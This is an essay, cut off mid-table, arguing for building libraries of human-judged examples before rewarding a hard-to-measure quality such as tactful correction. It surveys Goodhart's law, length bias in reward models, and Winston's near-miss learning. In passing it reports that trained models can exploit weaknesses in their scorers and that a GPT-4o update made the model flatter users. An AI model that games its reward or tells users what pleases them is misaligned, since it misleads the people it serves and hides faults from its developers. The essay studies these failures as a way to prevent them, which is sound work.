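# Collecting Judged Examples of a Quality Before Measuring or Rewarding It

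## Qualities that can be recognised before they can be measured

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write text in response to requests. Their developers want that text to have many properties, and a machine can check some of them, such as whether code runs or a sum is correct. Other properties are harder to check. Most readers can tell a tactful reply from a rude one, or good prose from padding, and can often say why in a particular case, but nobody has a formula that would reach the same verdicts on new text. A developer who wants such a property can train on the closest available measure, or can collect examples that people have judged, study them, and wait to train until a score has proved reliable. Collecting examples first is slower, and the argument for it starts with what happens to a score when a model is trained to raise it.

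### Quality, measure, proxy, reward

A *quality* is a property, wanted or unwanted, that people can recognise in particular outputs of a system, whether or not anyone can score it. For example, clarity is a quality of the instructions that come with a flat-packed bookshelf, because anyone who has built a few shelves can pick out a confusing leaflet.

A *measure* is a repeatable procedure that gives outputs a score meant to track the quality. For the leaflet, one could give it to twenty strangers and count how many build a bookshelf that stands. A *proxy* is a score that correlates with the quality in the cases seen so far but is not the quality itself. Average sentence length might be a proxy for clarity. Among leaflets by writers who were trying to be clear, shorter sentences probably go with clearer instructions, but cutting a muddled leaflet into five-word sentences would not make it clear.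 *Validity* is the degree to which the evidence supports interpreting a score as a statement about the quality.

A *reward* is a score that a training process tries to raise, whether or not it is a good measure of the quality the developer wants. A developer training a model to write leaflets might use the number of strangers who succeeded as the reward, or use sentence length as a proxy because it is easier to measure.

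### How a score gets pushed upward

*Optimization* means choosing outputs or training a model so that a score rises. In the simplest form, *best-of-n*, the model writes n candidate answers to one prompt, a scorer rates them, and the user gets only the one with the highest score. The model doesn't change. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) describes the method as widely used. Raising n from 4 to 400 optimizes the score more strongly, because the chosen answer is then a more extreme example of what the model can write.

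OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which explains a faulty ChatGPT update, describes how reinforcement learning changes a model. The model writes responses to a prompt, the developer's scoring system rates them, and training makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. Repeated over many prompts, this shifts the model's habits toward whatever earns high ratings. Developers commonly add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, explains that without this penalty, training may exploit weaknesses in the scorer instead of improving the answers.

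Code can supply the ratings where a fixed rule is enough. People can also supply them, but this is slow and costs money. A *judge model* is a language model prompted or trained to score outputs. A *reward model* is a trained model whose score developers use to train another model or to choose among its outputs.

Reward models usually learn from comparisons. Liu and colleagues point out that politeness, tone and creativity are hard to specify as one correct response, and that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write the ideal one. So annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick one. The standard statistical model then assumes that each answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of answer A beating answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

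P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit people's choices. The formula uses only the gaps, so adding ten points to every score would fit the choices equally well. A reward of 4 therefore means that an answer is better than one with a reward of 3 on the same prompt, judged by whatever influenced those choices, but not that it is good enough.

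### Goodhart's law, with length as the example

Goodhart's law is the observation that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the underlying point about monetary policy in 1975, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it the familiar wording in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), which discusses the auditing of British universities. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the pattern expected in machine learning. Raising a proxy improves the real goal at first, until the link between the two breaks and raising the proxy further does damage, a stage called *overoptimization*. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports this pattern for best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where accuracy rises and then falls as n grows.

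Length is easy to measure, and people comparing two answers lean slightly toward the longer one, because longer answers often contain more. In one test in *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used length itself as the score, drawing eight answers per prompt and keeping the longest. On a collection of everyday conversations, this nearly doubled the average reply from 59 to 117 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and simulated judges preferred the long replies to ordinary ones 52% of the time, where 50% means no gain. On technical questions from Stack Exchange, replies grew from 203 to 249 tokens and won 57% of the time. Length therefore carried some information about quality in technical answers, but almost none in conversation.

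A reward model can favour length without anyone intending it. Singhal and colleagues trained one on human choices between answers to general-knowledge questions. Its scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length, but it picked the answer people had preferred only 61.5% of the time. Reinforcement learning on that reward model increased the average answer from 100 tokens to 230. To separate the effect of length, the researchers sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared answers from before and after training within each bin. Only about 2% of the gain in reward remained. Few answers from before and after training were of similar length, so that figure is based on limited data, but a run that kept the model closer to its starting point gave 15%, which is still small. The win rates need more caution, because the simulated judges were language models and may also favour long answers.

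These models date from 2023, and developers have since tried to remove the bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics and found a length bias in every one, but its direction varied. An older model gave padded correct answers too much credit. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to discourage verbosity, penalised padding so heavily that they too often scored a short wrong answer above a long right one.

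Penalising length during training can also make a model less accurate and more confident. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reports this in one small model. Across the range of penalties, the average reply shrank from 204 tokens to 170, accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41, and the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Runs without the penalty showed no such damage. The penalty probably did this damage because short answers leave out hedges, and reward models tend to score unhedged text higher. A developer who tracked only length would have considered the penalty a success, though the size of the effect may not carry over to other models.

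Goodhart's law has exceptions. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) treats the gap between a proxy and the goal as an error term and discusses how that error behaves at the extremes. If very large errors are rarer than very large real merits, the top-scoring outputs are still good, which is known as "benign Goodhart". If very large errors are more common, selecting only the very highest scores mostly picks outputs with large errors. Someone who has only the proxy's scores cannot tell which case they are in, so they need another way to judge the quality.

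### An invented quality: tactful correction

Suppose a developer wants *tactful correction*, meaning a reply that tells users clearly and without condescension that they are wrong. Both this quality and the developer's efforts to capture it, described below, are invented for illustration.

A user preparing a school talk asks for a slide explaining that summer comes when the Earth is nearest the Sun. In fact the tilt of the Earth's axis causes the seasons, and the Earth is nearest the Sun in early January. Here are four replies the system might write.

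| Invented reply | Apologies | A reader's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| "One change before this goes on a slide: the seasons come from the tilt of the Earth's axis. The Earth is actually nearest the Sun in January. Here is a version built around the tilt." | 0 | Clear and respectful |
| "Sorry, but no. I'm sorry to be the one to say it, but most children learn this at school. It's the tilt. Apologies!" | 3 | Clear, but condescending |
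| "Sorry for the wait! Distance is a lovely way into the topic. Here is your slide." | 1 | Never corrects the error |
| "Wrong. It's the tilt." | 0 | Clear, but curt |

Counting apologies doesn't identify the best of these replies. The condescending reply has the most, so best-of-4 with apologies as the score would send it to the user. If fewer apologies scored higher, the best reply would tie with the curt one. Apologies have some connection with tact in ordinary conversation, but people can also apologise while being condescending, and a good correction may not need an apology.

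A thumbs-up button fails for a different reason, which is that the person pressing it is the one who was wrong. A user who gets the third reply receives the slide as requested, never learns of the mistake, and has every reason to be pleased. One who gets the first reply may be grateful, or may be annoyed at having to redo the talk. OpenAI found that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable responses, whereas a measure of correction should favour replies that point out the mistake. The rating also reflects everything else about the reply, including the layout of the slide. The developer could still use the ratings to find replies worth reading, since OpenAI also notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

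Someone could surely think of a better question to ask users, or a better thing to count. To check whether it was better, they would need replies like those in the table, with judgments they already had reason to trust.

### What an example library is

An *example library* is a maintained collection of outputs judged for one quality. Each *entry* records an output, its context and source, a label, the reason for the label, and who judged the output. The library holds clear successes, clear failures, and near-misses such as the curt reply above, which lacks the quality but would have it after a small change. Developers already keep several kinds of records that look similar.

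A benchmark is a shared test with a scoring rule. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines an evaluation as an input given to an AI system plus grading logic applied to the output. A benchmark applies the same questions and rule to each new system, whereas a library of judged examples stores outputs and has no rule for grading the next one. In the guide's sketch of a test for a customer-service agent, code can check whether the refund went through, while a judge model uses written criteria to grade whether the agent showed empathy for a frustrated customer. Somebody first has to work out what those criteria should be.

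A preference dataset contains choices between outputs, usually without reasons. Liu and colleagues print a record from one such dataset, PRISM, in which a user asks whether the system knows who the South African president is. One answer is just "Jacob Zuma". The other, which the user preferred, names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and suggests checking recent sources. The user may have preferred it because it was right, because it was longer, or because its tone was modest. The record doesn't show which, and a reward model trained on many such records can learn to favour any of these properties. Some datasets don't contain deliberate choices. In Singhal and colleagues' Stack Exchange data, for example, the "preferred" answer is the one with more upvotes. A library entry for the PRISM pair would record which property the judge had in mind and what in the text settled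 the judgement.

An incident log collects cases in which a system did harm. For tactful correction, it might include a complaint from a user humiliated by a reply. It would omit good replies, because they caused no harm, and most evasive ones, because the users left satisfied. A developer using only the log could learn what to avoid without learning what tactful correction looks like.

These records can supply cases for a library. Complaints and disputed comparisons are good places to look, and Anthropic advises teams to start an evaluation with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. But the records lack a judgment about one named quality and the reason for that judgment.

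### From cases to a measure to a training target

Judged cases can lead to a measure, and a measure can become something to train on, but each step takes further work. hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a practitioners' guide for teams building AI products, describes the early steps. An expert who knows the users reads outputs and writes open-ended notes on what is wrong with them. This happens before any detailed list of criteria exists, because reviewers working from a checklist overlook problems that aren't on it. The team then groups the notes into recurring types of failure. If a simple rule can detect a type, the team writes code for it. If detection takes judgment, the team labels more examples, builds a judge model, and compares its verdicts with the expert's on examples that weren't used to build it. The guide presents this as opinion about what works in most cases, and it covers testing products,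 not training models.

A measure good enough for a weekly chart can still be a bad reward. A judge model may agree with an expert on the replies a system writes today, but training on the judge's score will produce replies unlike those, and the judge has to agree with the expert on the new replies too.

Work on a quality may stop at any stage. hamel.dev advises against building an automated evaluator for every failure, since many are bugs that can be fixed immediately and a judge model takes a lot of work to get right. If judges cannot agree on what counts as condescending, the developer may go no further than having staff read examples of tactful correction before a release. Those examples can still affect what gets released. After its faulty update, OpenAI committed to blocking launches based on qualitative signals even when its metrics look good. A developer may also find a measure that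 matches the judges well, but use it only to compare successive versions of the system, not to train them.

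## The argument for collecting cases first, and the objections to it

The argument for collecting judged cases before training on a score has four premises.

1. Optimization raises a score by whatever raises it, including features that have nothing to do with the quality.
2. Before anyone has checked the score, nobody knows which features those are.
3. Competent people can judge cases before they can state a criterion.
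4. A judged case keeps its value under any later measure, whereas optimizing a bad score changes the outputs and can hide the fault.

A developer should therefore collect cases first, and leave the quality out of the training target until there is good reason to trust a measure of it.

The claims about scores are a reason to delay training, but they are little help unless there is something useful to do in the meantime. The argument therefore depends heavily on the claim about competent judges, and philosophers have disputed versions of that claim since Plato.

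### What else a score rewards

ChatGPT used to offer a choice of personalities, including a playful one named "Nerdy", and OpenAI trained the model with a reward meant to encourage that style. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that the reward also favoured metaphors about creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets the company audited, answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" tended to score higher than answers to the same problems without those words. Mentioning goblins was one way of sounding playful, so the reward encouraged it even though nobody had asked for it.

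OpenAI took months to find this out. After the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and staff began checking its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" in a few replies asked them to include the word, and the check showed that its use had risen by 175%. Staff found the connection to the reward only after GPT-5.4, when they noticed that Nerdy replies made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin".

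Some of the features a score rewards, such as length, are well known, so the premise that nobody knows them is too strong if taken literally. But developers rarely have a complete list, and correcting for one feature can let another gain influence, as the length penalty did.

The goblins also show a limit of collecting cases. OpenAI remarks that a single "little goblin" in an answer could be harmless or even charming, so a judge reading one reply at a time would probably have passed it. The fault was the repetition, and to catch that, someone has to read many replies together and look for what they share.

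### The demand for a definition

A sceptical manager might ask how anyone can label replies as tactful without first saying what tact is. Socrates asks much the same question in Plato's *Euthyphro*. As Cohen recounts in *Socrates on the Definition of Piety*, Euthyphro is about to prosecute his own father for murder and says that piety requires it. Socrates wonders whether Euthyphro knows enough about piety to be sure that the prosecution isn't impious. When Euthyphro offers his own conduct as an example of piety, Socrates replies that he asked for the one form that all pious things have in common, not for one or two of them.

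Socrates wants a definition for a practical reason. He points out that people who disagree about a number can do the arithmetic, and people who disagree about a weight can use a scale, but disagreements about right and wrong turn people into enemies because there is no such procedure for settling them. The definition would serve as the standard, so in the terms used here, he is asking for a measure. In the *Meno* he goes further and says he can't know whether virtue is teachable when he doesn't know what virtue is, just as someone who has no idea who Meno is can't know whether Meno is rich or good-looking.

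In 1966 the British philosopher Peter Geach called this way of thinking the "Socratic fallacy". Wolfsdorf (2004), in *The Socratic Fallacy and the Epistemological Priority of Definitional Knowledge*, quotes his argument at length. Geach says Socrates assumes that you can't know you are applying a term correctly unless you can give a general criterion for it, and that examples therefore can't help you find out what the term means. Geach answers that we know "heaps of things" without being able to define the words we use to say them. If people broadly agree about which things a term applies to, they can look for a criterion that fits those things, and if they agree on the criterion, they can use it to test examples. If they agree on neither, they can't tell whether they mean the same thing by the word, and any benefit from the discussion is accidental.

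Geach's answer supports the premise about competent judges, provided the judges agree on some examples to begin with. A developer who collects cases can work from that agreement to a criterion. But if one judge thinks "Wrong. It's the tilt." is refreshingly honest and another thinks it insulting, and they differ this way on most replies, more cases will not produce a criterion.

Scholars still dispute whether Socrates held the view that Geach attacked. Some argue that he wanted definitions only for hard cases, or for experts. Wolfsdorf thinks Socrates did hold it, at least for the virtues, and finds that he hardly ever worked from examples. By Wolfsdorf's count, the six standard dialogues of definition consider 25 proposed definitions, and only once does Socrates line up several examples (of courage) and ask what they share. Wolfsdorf thinks this is because virtues aren't plain to see. You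 can know it is raining by looking out of the window, but knowing that an act is just requires some account of why it is. Tact is more like justice than like rain, so the Socratic worry applies to it.

Prior (1998), in *Plato and the "Socratic Fallacy"*, argues that what Geach described is not a fallacy, because for Plato, knowing something requires being able to explain it. One can accept this and still start from examples. In Prior's account of how people classify things, they need only be reasonably confident that some of their examples are genuine, without knowing this of any particular one. Once they find the criterion, they can use it to turn that confidence into knowledge and to discard the examples that never belonged. A library can therefore begin with labels that are only probably right, provided its keepers expect to revise some of them.

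Geach and Prior both assume that there is a criterion to find. Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) gives a reason to doubt this for many ordinary words. We call both chess and a child's throwing a ball against a wall games, though only chess has winners and losers. Wittgenstein looked across board games, card games and ball games and found no feature common to all of them, only features that some share with others, as some members of a family have the same nose and others the same walk. He called this *family resemblance*. Successful corrections may also be related only in this way. One works through a joke, another through brevity, and a third by laying out the evidence so that users find the mistake themselves. They all correct the error, but they may have no other feature in common that a rude reply lacks.

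If tact is a family resemblance term, a definition will never come, which strengthens the case for starting with examples. But a developer should also expect less from the examples, since 500 cases might never yield a short list of necessary features. A measure could still work by comparing new replies with judged ones, though a reply can easily resemble a tactful one without being tactful. The curt reply about the seasons is brief, correct and free of apologies, like the good one, and the collection shows that these similarities aren't enough only if it includes a judgment on the curt reply.

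### A commission that agreed about cases

The best-known report of people agreeing on cases while differing on principles comes from a US commission on the ethics of research with human subjects, which worked from 1974 to 1978. Its eleven members, five scientists and six lawyers, theologians and other non-scientists, had to say when researchers could experiment on people such as young children and prisoners. Toulmin (1982), a philosopher on the commission's staff, writes in *Equity and Principles* that the members came close to agreement in almost every case, as long as they took one difficult class of cases at a time and compared it with clearer ones. Outsiders had expected many conflicting opinions. The members did differ in the reasons they gave, with Catholics appealing to Catholic principles and humanists to humanist ones. Toulmin thought that all of them were surer of their shared verdicts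 than of the principles supposed to justify them.

Albert Jonsen, one of the commissioners, remembered it similarly. In *The Birth of the Belmont Report*, he says that the members believed in principles but worked as casuists, people who reason from case to case. He and Toulmin later defended this method in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), which holds that moral understanding lies mainly in recognising clear examples of, say, cruelty or kindness that even a small child knows "at a glance".

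Clear failures gave the commission something to compare harder cases with. In a 2004 interview published by HHS, the US health department, Toulmin said the Tuskegee study had given the members an undoubtedly wicked example to use in this way. In that study, government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades, but Toulmin wrongly described it in the interview as an experiment with injections of cancerous material. He remembered his judgment of the study but not what happened in it, which is a good reason for a library to keep the case itself along with the label.

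The commission did agree on three principles, which its Belmont Report names: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. But Jonsen says that the commission didn't try to settle how to balance them. Tom Beauchamp, the philosopher who drafted the report, recalled in another HHS interview that when he asked the staff director what the principles meant, the director wasn't sure, and wasn't sure that the commission knew either.

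This evidence for the premise is suggestive but fairly weak. It rests on the recollections of two participants who later wrote a book in favour of reasoning from cases, and neither gives a count of how often members agreed before discussion. The commissioners persuaded each other, but agreement is more useful to a library when judges reach the same verdict separately. The commissioners also had a practical motive to agree. Benjamin (1995), in *The Value of Consensus*, quotes the chairman of a later commission as saying that such a body has only the power of persuasion and can't persuade anyone without near unanimity.

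Benjamin also describes a hospital committee that could not agree on whether pregnant Jehovah's Witnesses could refuse a life-saving blood transfusion, as other adult Witnesses could. Some members thought the woman had a right to decide what happened to her body, while some physicians considered the fetus a second patient. After two years and several reversals, the committee gave up on guidelines and described the competing principles instead. Studying cases didn't help because the members disagreed about whose interests counted. Judges of tactful correction could fail to agree for the same reason, for example if some think their main duty is to protect the user's feelings and others think it is to the schoolchildren who will see the slide.

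In *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms in Bioethics*, Beauchamp argues that cases alone cannot support a moral judgment. He gives the example of a person who will die without another person's bone marrow. No set of facts about the two people implies that the second ought to donate, unless one adds a value, such as a duty to help others survive. On his view, a case becomes a clear example only because people already accept some norm, and without stable norms little stops a bad analogy from spreading from one case to the next. He says casuistry declined after 1650 partly because rival casuists could justify opposite conclusions.

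This is compatible with the premise that people can judge before they can state a criterion, since a person can apply a norm without being able to put it into words. But it means that judged cases reflect the judges' values. Ten judges from one office may agree because they share a view of politeness that many users don't, and their agreement would then be weak evidence about tact in general. Recording reasons and choosing judges from different backgrounds both make such values easier to notice.

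### What lasts when the measure changes

Once people have judged the curt reply about the seasons, they can use it to check an apology count, a judge model, a rubric, or a method nobody has thought of yet, while an old score is much less useful. hamel.dev's *Evals* (2024) records a consultation with the maker of a text-message service for people who care for sick or disabled relatives. He had begun tracking "coherence", "fluency" and "relevance". His adviser asked whether a rise from 3.72 to 4.2 would mean that the service had improved, and said that nobody would know. The adviser recommended starting with a spreadsheet of real conversations and what went wrong in each. One sample row describes an assistant that suggests respite care without acknowledging that it had discussed this with the user the week before. Anyone can understand that complaint years later, whatever scoring system is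 in use.

The label on a case goes out of date sooner than the case does. Judges change their criteria as they grade, which is known as criteria drift, so a label from the first week may not match one from the tenth. The output, its context and the judge's reason stay useful because they let somebody judge the case again. Cases can also become less useful as models change. If later models never write anything like "Sorry, but no", an entry about that phrase is still correct but tests very little.

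Optimizing a bad score can hide its fault by removing the variation that would reveal it. Suppose half of a system's replies open with praise for the user's question. Judges can compare replies with and without the praise and discover that it sounds condescending. If training on a score that favours praise pushes it into nearly every reply, the rising score looks like success, but judges can no longer make that comparison from current outputs.

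A developer who keeps the old model can undo some of this. The damage from a bad score is usually repairable, but the repair may come too late for the next model. OpenAI removed the reward that favoured mentions of creatures, filtered its training data and retired the Nerdy personality. However, GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and its fine-tuning data already contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. OpenAI describes a loop in which a model's outputs become training material for later models, so a habit can persist after the reward that produced it is gone.

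### Objections to waiting

Training can affect a quality even when that quality isn't part of the training target. OpenAI applied the goblin reward only to replies in the Nerdy personality, yet mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion in replies without it. Similarly, a reward for agreeable conversation could make a model less willing to tell users they are wrong, and an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, did make it flatter people. So a developer who trains on everything except tactful correction may end up with less of it.

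The remedy is to keep checking the quality without rewarding it. The developer keeps a fixed set of prompts in which the user has made a mistake. Before each release, people compare the new model's replies with the current model's, without knowing which is which, and can block the release if the new replies are worse. This protects against large declines in quality better than small ones. If one reply in a hundred humiliates the user, a sample of 100 replies will contain no such reply about 37% of the time. If the developer keeps adjusting a model until it passes, the sample gradually becomes a target too, though a much weaker one than a reward applied to millions of replies.

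Another objection, which is sometimes right, is that even a weak measure may be better than none if the developer uses it lightly. Suppose that, across the replies a system writes now, a score has a correlation of 0.3 with tact, and the two follow a joint normal distribution. If the developer samples four replies and keeps the one with the highest score, that reply will score on average about one standard deviation above the mean. Its tact will then average about 0.3 standard deviations above the mean, a modest improvement without any training. If the correlation were −0.3, the same procedure would reduce tact by the same amount.

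So the developer needs to know at least whether the correlation is positive or negative for the kind of conversation in question, because correlations can vary between kinds. Length, for example, was a better guide for technical answers than for everyday chat. Finding out requires judged cases, but about 85 judged replies give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 with a conventional statistical test.

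Light use of a score makes sense when that check has come out well, the developer only chooses among a few replies the system would have written anyway, a bad choice does little harm, and someone can switch the selection off. Training on the score is riskier because it changes the replies themselves. This objection succeeds against a strict reading of the conclusion, because a developer needs some cases before using a score at all but can use it lightly before the library is finished.

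Another objection is that collecting cases takes time. One person would need 50 hours to judge 500 replies and write a reason for each, at six minutes per reply. A first look takes much less time. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, advise people to annotate at least 30 records of user interactions themselves before an AI agent suggests others. They recommend a working pool of about 100, and stopping when new reviews no longer reveal new kinds of failure or change the existing ones. Their figures come from experience and apply to finding faults, which takes fewer cases than testing a reward. Still, some of this work isn't extra, since a developer who trained on a draft score straight away would also need judged replies to find out whether it had worked.

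Lost time is harder to make up, because users go on getting curt or evasive corrections while the developer collects cases. The developer can help them without training on a score, for example by rewriting the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding tool, by adding an instruction to limit the model's mentions of goblins. But if the lack of a quality is causing serious harm now and instructions don't fix it, using a rough measure early may be worth the risk.

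### Two teams and a better measure

Two hypothetical teams start with the same model and want it to correct people tactfully. The scoring team uses a judge model to rate replies for tact and immediately trains on the ratings. Nobody has noticed that this judge model gives higher ratings to replies that open with praise. The collecting team leaves tact out of training and spends three months having people judge 500 replies and write down their reasons. Then a better judge model becomes available.

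By then the scoring team has a model that praises nearly every question and a chart showing three months of rising scores. The new judge model gives many of the model's replies low marks. It may be penalizing the empty praise, or it may have a quirk of its own, such as penalizing exclamation marks. The team can't tell which, because its only evidence about tact is the old judge's ratings. It now has to collect human judgments, but the current model's replies are poor material because so few of them lack the praise. If the team kept the original model, it can generate replies from that, but it will be roughly where the collecting team was three months earlier.

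The collecting team can run both judge models on its 500 replies in an afternoon and read the ones where they disagree with people. If the 500 are a fair sample and a judge model agrees with about 80% of the labels, the margin of error is about plus or minus 3.5 percentage points, small enough to distinguish it from a model that agrees with 70%. With 30 replies, the margin would be about 14 points. If the new judge model is no better than the old one, the team will find out before training on it. When the next model appears, the team can test it on the same replies, with new labels where the human judges have changed their minds.

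Unlike the collecting team, the scoring team has thousands of replies showing what happens when a model is trained on a judge model's scores. The collecting team's replies come from a model not trained for tact, and may include hardly any insincere praise. A judge model could do well on all 500 cases and still reward praise once training began, so the collecting team will need further tests under optimization before it trains. And if the draft score had happened to be good, the scoring team's users would have had three months of better corrections. A developer with enough staff and computing power could get much of the benefit of both approaches by training an unreleased copy of the model on the draft score and giving its replies to the people judging cases.

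## What an example library contains and how to see what it lacks

In the invented example used from here on, the team's library for tactful correction holds 500 judged replies after three months of collecting: 200 clear successes, 150 near-misses and 150 clear failures. How much the team can later settle with the library depends on which replies it kept and what it wrote down about each.

### Three kinds of entry

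A *clear success* is an output that judges agree has the quality, and a *clear failure* is one that plainly lacks it. A *near-miss* also lacks the quality, but differs in only one or a few respects from an output that has it. For example, the good reply about the seasons becomes a near-miss if "as most children know" is added to its explanation, because the reply is then condescending even though the facts and the new slide are unchanged.

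A near-miss should still be a clear failure, and a judge should be as sure that the edited reply fails as that the evasive one does. Borderline cases, on which judges may well disagree, have a different use. *Autorubric* (2026), a framework for grading outputs against written criteria, includes ten to twenty deliberately ambiguous samples to stress-test judge models, such as a polite and appropriate refusal that leaves the question unanswered.

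The terms "success" and "near-miss" sound odd when the quality is unwanted. In a library for hatefulness, the successes are hateful messages and the near-misses are harmless messages that resemble them.

"Near miss" has a different meaning in accident reporting. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on security incidents involving AI agents, describes near misses as events that could have caused harm but did not. Some industries must report them. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) gives the example of American nuclear power, where operators must report an event that could have caused a fault in the backup cooling system, even if no fault occurred and the backup wasn't needed.

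A near-miss in an example library is an example that was almost good. Accident investigators use the term for an event that almost had a bad outcome. If a model writes a humiliating reply and a network fault stops it from reaching the user, an investigator would record a near miss, but the reply belongs in the library as a clear failure.

### Winston's arch

Learning from near-misses goes back to an early AI program. Winston's MIT doctoral thesis, *Learning structural descriptions from examples* (1970), showed how a computer could learn a concept such as "arch" from a few scenes built out of toy blocks. Minsky and Papert's *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence* (1971) describes how the program builds a description of each scene that lists the blocks and the relations between them, such as one block supporting another.

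1. The teacher shows two upright blocks with a third lying across them, and says that this is an arch. The program stores the description.
2. In the next scene the uprights touch, and the teacher says that this is not an arch. The program compares the two descriptions, finds that the contact is new, and marks contact as forbidden.
3. Now the uprights no longer support the top block. This isn't an arch either, so the program marks support as required.
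4. Finally a wedge lies across the uprights instead of a brick, and the teacher says that this is an arch. The program looks for the smallest class it knows that contains both bricks and wedges, finds "prism", and allows any prism on top.

The program has learned that an arch is a prism supported by two upright blocks that don't touch. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture 15*, which teaches the same example, calls the rejected scenes near misses. The lecturer stresses that the student learns something definite from one example, without 10,000 trials.

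A single example can do this because it leaves only one explanation. If two scenes differ only in whether the uprights touch, and only one is an arch, that difference must be the reason. If they differed in five respects, the reason could be any one of them or any combination, which makes 31 possibilities.

This reasoning fails if the description leaves out the feature that mattered. In MIT OpenCourseWare's *mega recitation 7 near misses arch learning*, a program has been given only blue lamps, then gets a red one that is otherwise identical and labelled as a near miss. It may infer that lamps have to be blue. If the teacher had rejected the red lamp for a loose wire, and the program's descriptions didn't cover wiring, it would still infer that colour was the reason. Minsky and Papert say Winston's program needed priorities, so that support and contact counted for more than colour. They also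 warn examples in the wrong order could put it "irreparably off the track".

The curt reply, "Wrong. It's the tilt.", is a less precise near-miss than the one about what most children know, because it differs from the good reply in three ways. It opens with "Wrong", leaves out the fact about January, and offers no new slide. To find out which change makes it curt, the team can write three versions of the good reply, each with one of the changes, and ask people to judge them. If only the version with "Wrong" fails, the opening is the problem. If all three pass, the curtness comes from a combination, and the team needs to test the changes in pairs.

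### Contrast sets and HateCheck

Linguists call two words such as "bat" and "pat" a minimal pair because changing one sound changes the meaning. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) used similarly small changes to test language software. They worried that models could pass tests by exploiting accidental patterns in the questions. In one collection of sentence pairs, where the task was to say whether one sentence follows from the other, the word "cat" almost never appeared when the answer was yes. A model could use that pattern to do well on test questions from the same collection without understanding the sentences.

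The researchers took questions from ten existing tests and made small edits that usually changed the right answer. The edited versions of a question form its *contrast set*. A model is consistent on a set only if it gets every version right, including the original. Models scored lower on the edited questions in all ten tests. For example, a model that judged whether a reviewer liked a film dropped from 93.8% to 84.2%.

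The most striking result came from a parser that scored 95.7% on a standard test but was consistent on only 17.3% of 150 sets of sentences like "We ate spaghetti with forks" and "We ate spaghetti with meatballs". "With forks" goes with "ate", while "with meatballs" goes with "spaghetti". The parser mostly used the words before the phrase to decide what it went with, and hardly ever changed its choice when the phrase changed. An ordinary test could easily have missed this because any particular group of words is rare.

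The edited questions might have been harder. To check, the researchers answered at least 100 original questions and their edited versions on each of four tests, and nobody answered questions they had edited. Their own scores were 0.4 to 6.8 points lower on the edited versions, less than half the models' drop on every test. They also advise against looking at a model's answers while editing, because the test would then fit that model's faults. The same concern applies to a library if its entries are meant to outlast the current model.

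In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) applied the method to software that detects hate speech. They interviewed 21 staff from 16 organisations that deal with online hate, and wrote 29 groups of short test messages. Eleven groups contain harmless messages, each a minimal change from a hateful one, such as "I love immigrants" for "I hate immigrants". Perspective, a detector made by a Google company, correctly flagged 89.5% of the hateful messages but also flagged more than half of the harmless ones. It classified as harmless only 3.8% of sentences like "No Muslim deserves to die", and 15.6% of messages that quoted hate in order to denounce it. The results show how a detector that reacts to words can look good until someone tests it on near-misses, though they date from December 2020 and are little evidence about current detectors.

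Röttger and colleagues kept only cases with clear labels. They left out humour because the people they interviewed did not agree on when a joke is hateful. After five people had labelled each of 3,901 messages, they also dropped 173 to remove unclear ones. This makes a test easier to interpret but leaves out some of the hardest material. A library for tactful correction built this way might contain no jokes, though joking is one way to tell people they are wrong. Near-misses can also be hard to translate. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages, but most of them have no direct equivalent for reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use harmlessly, so it omits that category.

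More recent work also uses near-misses in training. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), a language model writes pairs of answers that differ mainly in one attribute that matters, and a reward model learns from them which answer is better. An edit can accidentally change something else, such as formatting, so the method adds pairs labelled as ties to teach the reward model to ignore such differences.

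*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) uses a checklist to identify near-misses, counting 281 tasks in which an AI system failed exactly one item. When the researchers removed that item and ran the tasks again, 99% passed, which suggests that nothing else was wrong. Nobody has such a checklist for tact yet, so a person has to make the edit and judge the result.

### What an entry records

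Here are three invented entries, one of each kind.

| Field | Clear success | Near-miss | Clear failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | "Make a slide saying that summer comes when the Earth is nearest the Sun." | The same request | "Polish my cover letter. It says I doubled sales, from 40 units to 60." |
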